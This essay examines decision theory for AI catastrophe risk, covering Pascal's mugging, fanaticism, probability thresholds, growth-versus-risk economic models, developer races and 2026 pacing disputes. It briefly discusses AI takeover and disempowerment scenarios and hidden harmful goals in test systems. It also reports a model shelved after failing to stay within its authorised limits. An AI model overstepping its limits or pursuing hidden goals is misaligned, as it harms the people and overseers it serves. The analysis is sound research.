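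Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to reason this way would let such threats override all its other goals. He would not have paid, but he had no solution to the problem. One idea was to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that need a lot of computing power, but this would also make it more likely that the galaxies are just lights on a painted backdrop, which would need less computing power than real galaxies. A reader objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill people because you did pay. That helps only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference would determine whether you should pay.

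Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. At first Pascal has a good answer. He gives the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much. If p(x) is the probability of receiving x, the promise is worth

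x × p(x)

so a bigger promise is worth no more if p(x) falls at least as fast as x rises.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

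### Where AI risk differs, and where it doesn't

Critics sometimes describe spending on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term applies only when the probability is very small and the stakes are very high, and compares work on existential risk to voting. Most published estimates of the AI risk are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2, far above 1 in 10 quadrillion.

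Another difference is that the mugger can respond to Pascal's doubts by promising more. Someone who argues from the deaths of people now alive can't raise the stakes in this way, because only about 8 billion people are alive. If a sceptic shows that the programme would lower the risk by 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 40,000, the case for it fails.

For the same reason, a mugger would get very little from a government that values lives as US agencies do. At $10 million a life, lowering every American's risk of death by 1 in 10 quadrillion is worth 34 cents in total.

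The case for a programme again resembles Pascal's mugging when its supporters answer doubts about the probability by counting future people. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^30 saves 10^22 lives on average, and the programme looks like a good investment under any realistic amount of doubt. The resemblance also returns when there is no evidence that a programme works and its supporters say only that the chance must surely be more than 1 in 65,000. The mugger argues similarly when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible.

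Kokotajlo (2018) thinks it is naive to dismiss longtermists as victims of Pascal's mugging, and equally naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. He finds it hard to construct a view that rejects mainstream longtermist projects without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

### A chain of good trades

The difficulty arises even without magic powers or multiplying value by probability. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 10-year ticket with a 0.1% chance of failing. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and so on for 50,000 trades.

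| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

1. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each ticket seems better than the one before.
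2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This principle is transitivity, and it implies that the last ticket is better than the first.
3. But anyone who takes the last ticket gives up a certain year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the last ticket "recklessness", which is nearly the same as fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates the idea with two worlds, Utopia and Mega Utopia. However good Utopia is, a fanatic would give up a guaranteed Utopia for a tiny chance of Mega Utopia, if Mega Utopia is good enough. Unlike the one percent doctrine, fanaticism doesn't treat a small chance as a certainty.

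Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism can refuse one of the trades, but they must then hold that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize could make up for a 0.1% fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The Global Priorities Institute gives the example of someone who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

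A raffle shows why timidity is hard to defend. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. In a second version, a win saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins have a fault and save only 999. In a third, a win saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if there is a fault. With each change, a win saves ten times as many lives if there is no fault, and one fewer if there is. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person can end up preferring the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

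Recklessness has its own problems. A gamble that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on has infinite expected value, because each possible prize adds 1. Recklessness therefore implies that the gamble is better than any prize it could pay, so a reckless person would trade whatever they won for another turn. It also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, is better than any finite benefit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a fanatic would therefore spend all their time chasing such chances, since nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible.

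The remaining option is to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the previous one, but also prefers the first to the last, would pay a small fee for each exchange and then pay again to get the original ticket back.

The paradox matters much less to a government that counts only people now alive, because the number of lives it could save reaches its limit before the probability of success becomes tiny. If that number starts at one and grows tenfold with each trade, it exceeds the world's population after ten trades, when the chance of success is still 99%.

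### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism treat it as a mistake. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives the example of choosing between two $2,000 donations. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria, and the other pays for research on a form of matter that might let an infinite number of happy minds exist in the distant future. A fanatic chooses the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

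Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance.

He then looks at what someone has to believe to reject fanaticism. Suppose they think a one-in-a-billion chance of saving people is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, however many it could save. If they still think the same chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, their ranking changes when the numbers of people are multiplied by 1,000, although the choice has the same structure. They can avoid this by saying that the gamble is never better than saving even one person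 for certain. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, between one in a billion and certainty, where a tiny benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as saving any number of people at the lower one.

Another problem with rejecting fanaticism is that your choices can then depend on your uncertainty about events that nobody can now affect. Suppose you don't know how much good and bad happened in ancient Egypt, and you judge each option by the total value of all history. You can save one person for certain or take a 1-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number. If your uncertainty about Egypt has fat enough tails and a spread of about a million lives, then once you add it to both options, saving one person barely changes the probability of reaching any given total. The gamble then gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better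 chance of reaching some. Even an opponent of fanaticism should therefore prefer the gamble, but only because they don't know what happened in Egypt.

Wilkinson makes this stranger with a case in which the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and years of research could remove it. Opponents of fanaticism have to prefer the gamble before doing the research, even though they would conclude that it was no better than the certain life whatever they found.

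These are serious objections to a general rule against fanaticism, but they don't oblige a government to be fanatical. Wilkinson assumes that value adds up across lives without limit, and he compares how good the options are without addressing what officials may do with taxpayers' money. According to the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer a middle position called permissivism, which allows people's preferences to be incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

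### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which would let Pascal keep his wallet. The philosopher Nicholas Smith supports a similar rule because people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. He argues that since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, a practical rule should also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning applies to the margin. If people may ignore anything below 1 in a million, they need some leeway there too, so they may ignore 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the margin varies from one choice to another. That version can avoid this result but doesn't always rule out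 fanaticism.

The proposed thresholds for ignoring a small probability differ enormously. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. The AI programme's risk reduction of 1 in 40,000 is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. The reduction from one dollar of the programme's spending is above Monton's threshold, while the reduction from ten cents is below it.

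Almost any risk can be divided into parts small enough to fall below a threshold. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 20,000, each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so Buffon would ignore all of them, even though the game pays about $10,000 on average. Similarly, if we divide a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe equally among ten years, six developers and four causes, each of the 240 possibilities has a probability of 1 in 24,000, which Buffon would also ignore.

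Thresholds also lead to odd decisions about risks on either side of them. An official who followed Buffon would treat a risk of 1 in 20,000 the same as one of 1 in 20 million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who treats a possibility as having zero probability will refuse any bet on it, however generous.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, called tail discounting, which ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into 240 kinds no longer makes the rule ignore it, because together they still make up the worst 1% of results. Suppose the rule ignores the worst 0.01%. That leaves a 0.99% chance of catastrophe, which the AI programme lowers to 0.9875%, so its effect counts in full. But if the original risk were only 0.005%, the rule would ignore the whole catastrophe,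 and even eliminating it would matter only as a tie-breaker. Whether a policy counts can therefore depend on how large the risk was to begin with, even if the policy reduces it by the same amount.

Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse ignoring probabilities below a threshold, because the threshold is still arbitrary. If it is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good.

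### Many small contributions

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that longtermism holds even if we ignore very small probabilities. According to the Global Priorities Institute, she rejects three arguments against it: that the risks are too unlikely to count, that a vast future is too unlikely to count, and that nobody has a large enough chance of making a difference.

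Only the argument about making a difference could undermine AI policy. Suppose 40 governments each spend $10 billion, and each lowers the risk by 1 in 40,000. Together they lower it by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. If each government ignored its own contribution as too small, they would lose the whole benefit. Voters would make the same mistake if they all stayed at home. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to what the group can achieve together.

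Joining forces helps only when the contributions add up, so this reply doesn't show that every tiny contribution is worth making. If a million people pay Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he has magic powers and will keep his word is still 1 in 10 quadrillion. For AI, contributions add up if different projects find different faults, but not if all the projects depend on the same mistaken idea about how to control a very capable system.

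### A limit on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose that n happy days or lives have the value

n × M / (n + M)

where M is the limit. For small n this is almost exactly n, but it can never exceed M. If M is a trillion happy days, a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of any reward is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet.

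The same formula barely changes the case for protecting people alive today. With a limit of a trillion lives, saving 8 billion people counts as saving 7.9 billion, while saving 100 trillion future people counts as saving only 990 billion, about a hundredth of the actual number. Someone who accepts such a limit can support the $10 billion programme without accepting the largest longtermist claims.

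But there is no obvious way to choose M, and a limit has strange implications when we are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10 billion years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. If 10 billion years is almost at the limit, raising the reward to 10^80 years isn't worth one extra second of misery for tails. Whether we are close to the limit may also depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, which seems irrelevant to whether we should help people here.

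A limit on losses is worse. If the formula measures the badness of deaths and M is 4 billion, then 4 billion deaths count as 2 billion and 8 billion deaths count as about 2.7 billion. A government using it would prefer a 70% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of half the world, even though the 70% chance would kill 1.6 billion more people on average.

### Adjusting weak estimates

The answers so far are about how to combine the estimated probability and value, but we can also doubt the estimates themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2011 post that we can't take expected value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. He proposed combining each new estimate with a prior, which is what we would have expected before seeing the estimate. The weaker the evidence for the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior.

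Suppose the net benefits of public programmes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 for each dollar spent. An analyst estimates a benefit of X, with a standard error of e. The adjusted estimate is

X × 10² / (10² + e²)

The table assumes that the error is as large as the estimate itself.

| Estimated net benefit per dollar | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| $1 | $0.99 |
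| $10 | $5.00 |
| $100 | $0.99 |
| $1,000 | $0.10 |

Beyond a certain point, we should expect a smaller benefit when the claimed benefit is larger, because the claim is more likely to reflect an error than a real opportunity. This adjustment has a limited effect on Shulman and Thornley's case, in which the benefits per dollar of cost are $1.60 in the cautious version and about $20 in the most favourable one. If the claim is that a dollar saves a future life worth $10 million, the adjustment reduces the expected benefit to a thousandth of a cent.

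The result depends on the prior, however. A bell curve treats programmes with enormous benefits as practically impossible, but whether they are is much of what the dispute is about. A prior with fat tails, like those in Weitzman's dismal theorem, would reduce a large estimate of benefits by less. It is also unclear which past programmes AI safety research resembles. The adjustment can also favour spending. If similar research has usually been worth its cost, a sceptic with a weakly supported estimate that AI safety research achieves nothing should raise it towards that record.

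Better evidence reduces the adjustment. With a standard error of $10 instead of $100, the $100 estimate falls only to $50. An official who doubts a large claim therefore has a reason to fund a test of it before funding the whole programme.

### When risks don't average out

Another of Monton's reasons for ignoring tiny probabilities is that people live only once. Expected value is often defended on the grounds that if someone makes the same kind of gamble often enough, their average result will be close to the expected value. But nobody lives long enough to make a 1-in-10-quadrillion gamble that many times.

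Governments repeat many of their gambles. If airbags save 5,000 Americans in an average year and crashes are independent, they will save between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 19 years out of 20. The AI programme saves 125,000 people worldwide on average, but there is a 39,999-in-40,000 chance that it saves nobody. A country also can't repeat this gamble after losing it, because humanity would be extinct.

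Wilkinson replies that many people and institutions make separate decisions that affect the world, so maximising expected value can still be a good policy for all of them together. This answer is good for separate dangers but weaker for extinction, because extinction would end every other project at the same time.

The lack of repetition can strengthen a government's case for prevention. Homeowners buy fire insurance, although most will never make a claim, because they can afford the premium and can't afford to lose the house. Similarly, the AI programme costs each American about $30 and makes the worst outcome less likely, so caution is a reason to support it, as long as it is not likely to backfire. Caution is a reason for Pascal not to pay the mugger, because he would be giving up something certain for a remote chance of a prize.

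Averaging makes no difference for someone who cares only about their own survival. Over the decade, the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 72,000, which is close to the reduction airbags provide in one year.

Averaging over many cases does matter for learning whether the money works. Regulators can compare deaths in cars with and without airbags, but a government that funded 100 programmes like this one, each against a separate danger, would have only about a 1-in-400 chance of preventing even one catastrophe. It would have to judge the programmes by intermediate results, such as whether researchers can find a harmful goal that someone has hidden in a test system.

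## The cost of slowing AI down

A government can also reduce the risk by delaying or forbidding the technology that creates it. This may cost the government almost nothing, but people then go without the technology's benefits, and AI could make them much richer and healthier. Terrorism and asteroids don't raise this problem, because nobody loses anything of value when a plot fails or an asteroid misses.

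Suppose AI would raise US growth from 2% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would leave the economy about $2.5 trillion smaller at the end of that year, 250 times the cost of the $10 billion programme, and the economy would remain smaller than it would have been without the delay. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points to make up for the first year's loss alone. But this calculation assumes that an extra dollar is equally valuable however rich people become.

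### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) begins with a model in which AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The paper values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% that AI adds, so society should use it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

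As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, which happens sooner if extra consumption loses value faster. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, society should use AI for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to that person, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

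Poorer people have more reason to accept risk. Under the second assumption, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves mortality | AI makes consumption infinite at once, with no change in mortality |
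|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to about a half | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Falls to an eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The 4.9% takes four steps to work out.

1. Let c be consumption, with today's level set at 1. Wellbeing in a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7.
2. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 2% a year. Half of this is for mortality, and half is for impatience after allowing for births. A constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
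3. The 1/c term shrinks as people get richer. It subtracts 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 if growth stays at 2%, and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 if growth is 10%. The totals are 325 without AI and 341.7 with it.
4. Society breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 equals 325. That is a risk of 4.9%.

Even infinite consumption would raise total wellbeing only to 350, so it adds little to the acceptable risk. Longer lives add far more because people get extra years at close to maximum wellbeing. If AI halves mortality, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, total wellbeing rises to 458, and the acceptable risk is 29%.

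Jones's 1% mortality rate implies that people have 100 years left on average, although his $250,000 figure is based on 40. With 40 years left, the 4.9% rises to 5.6% and the 29% to 40%.

These limits apply to the chance of catastrophe if someone builds the technology. Ord puts that chance at 20% for human-level AI. In the middle row, 20% is far too high if AI brings only growth, but acceptable if it also halves mortality.

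Caring more about the future can lower or raise the limit. With very little discounting, the 7.1% limit in the table falls to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a longer future. If AI also halves mortality, the limit instead rises to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk is lower. As in his later work, he treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the deaths, so anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk.

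### When it would be better not to build it

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the future into four steps. Such AI arrives with probability p₁, and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change, which has probability p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

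p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step is 50% likely, this comes to about 19%. The outcome is good if the technology never arrives, if it arrives but people stay in charge, or if it takes over and serves people well. Growiec and Prettner think only the last of these brings explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

An AI system could cause bad outcomes without being hostile. It might optimize a measure of welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. It might fail to detect that rapid growth is making the planet dangerous, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

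In their main case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and an extra dollar is worth about a third as much when consumption doubles. A planner acting for everyone would then develop the technology only under these conditions:

- If extinction would come immediately or not at all, the risk must be below 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to come eventually, it must be at least 196 years after the takeover.
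- If the risk of immediate extinction is 0.003%, the chance that the AI's uncorrected goals cause extinction 50 years later must be below 1.2%.

If the yearly danger keeps growing as people get richer, the planner would never develop it.

The low limits depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of what people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year. In their main case, people that far above the minimum already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that money could ever bring, so growth can't justify much risk. They also value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, while Jones values it at six. Using Jones's figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, which is still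 below Ord's 20%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk. Here they assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much when consumption doubles, which makes growth more valuable and a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. People would still give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

This is because these people expect their consumption to grow by 30% a year. With the same inputs, postponing the rapid growth by about eight years would be as bad for them as the 10% risk. If eight years of safety work could remove the risk, they should wait.

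Growiec and Prettner add that people would pay at least 10% of consumption even if the risk were as low as AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But that figure is based on a risk of about 2% that applies only once AI has taken over. In the scenario they use to illustrate LeCun's view, a takeover is so unlikely that the overall risk is about 0.01%, which is 200 times smaller.

### Waiting instead of stopping

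In Jones's second model, the choice is between building AI now and never building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to wait before building it. He counts only people now alive and compares them to a patient considering a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

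(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, and Bostrom's later models allow for that.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better. In Bostrom's basic model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying during each year they wait for the technology. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than 2.5% of its current level. If the risk starts at 50%, the chance of survival must rise by more than 1.25 percentage points in the first year.

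| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of its current level | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3.5% |

The table uses a simplified version of the model, but it reproduces Bostrom's finding that very slow and very fast progress both favour an earlier launch. Most of the delays he calculates are under ten years. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Test results could shorten or lengthen that pause, if whoever is in charge would act on them.

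The 2.5% figure overstates the harm of a short delay. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The two figures are compatible over a lifetime, because mortality among people now alive will rise as they age, but fewer people would die in the first few years of a delay than his model assumes.

Even if superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would save more people now alive than it would let die if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If 10^14 future lives also count, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough. Bostrom left future generations for later work, and including them would probably favour much longer delays.

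The benefit of building superintelligence soon also depends on having no other way to get the medicine. Bostrom accepts that it might be best to wait 50 years if other research, or more limited AI, were about to slow ageing by 90%.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in an online discussion of the paper expects people to quote it as an argument for acceleration despite its qualifications. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of a better one.

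### Could faster growth make people safer?

The case for delay depends on stopping technological development being safer than continuing it, which may not be true if dangerous technologies already exist, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If nuclear and biological weapons carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, a society that stopped developing would face a total risk of more than 10% after about 105 years, and the risk would keep accumulating.

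In their model, growth can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Above that rate, society again has to choose between wealth and safety.

Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period that would last 50 years at the present rate of progress, with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total falls to about 5%. But rushed experiments could raise the yearly risk. If it doubles to 0.4%, the total goes back to about 10%, and if it quadruples to 0.8%, the total is about 18%.

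Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow for this exception and a second, that governments may handle the danger extremely badly. The good outcome requires society to spend more on safety as it gets richer. According to Growiec and Prettner, humanity survives in the 2025 model only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough, with the rest going to safety, and no government today is planning for anything close to that.

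The argument is also weaker for AI than for growth in general. In the 2024 version, progress speeds up in every field at once, so protective technologies advance faster along with dangerous ones. Slowing only the most dangerous AI work, while research on vaccines and AI safety continues, could lower the risk even if a general slowdown would raise it.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objects that even rich countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, wealth alone won't make them careful.

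### Why developers race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. With more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

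Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. A company can then expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

if it wins, and −20 if a rival wins. Every company would be better off if they all stopped, since each would then get zero. But a company that stops alone only makes it more likely that it ends up with −20.

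According to Dziuda, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this is why companies race despite the danger. It could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions in it. A rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. One company can also make the race safer by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe it. They can then slow down too, with less risk of falling behind.

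Limiting every company's computing power doesn't always make AGI safer. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make it safer, because companies put enough of those resources into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In some cases, the model is also an argument for a cautious public project.

Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may release AI too early to get ahead, or hold back too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Choi and colleagues expect a damaging race to be more likely when companies use similar technology.

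### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In September 2026, some AI companies called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

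President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*. On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of those measures limits how fast the companies develop AI. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, but that appointment doesn't impose a slowdown either.

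These positions are weak evidence of how much would be lost by slowing AI down. Someone could oppose a slowdown because they think the risk is low, because they expect enormous benefits, or because they doubt that China would slow down too. Altman and Amodei could support one because they fear a catastrophe, or because common rules would ease competitive pressure.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because the company gave something up. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A leading company will therefore accept some delay when it sees a specific danger in its own systems. But customers could still use other models, so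 the public lost much less than it would if every company stopped. A pause by one company also removes much less of the risk, because other companies' models remain in use.
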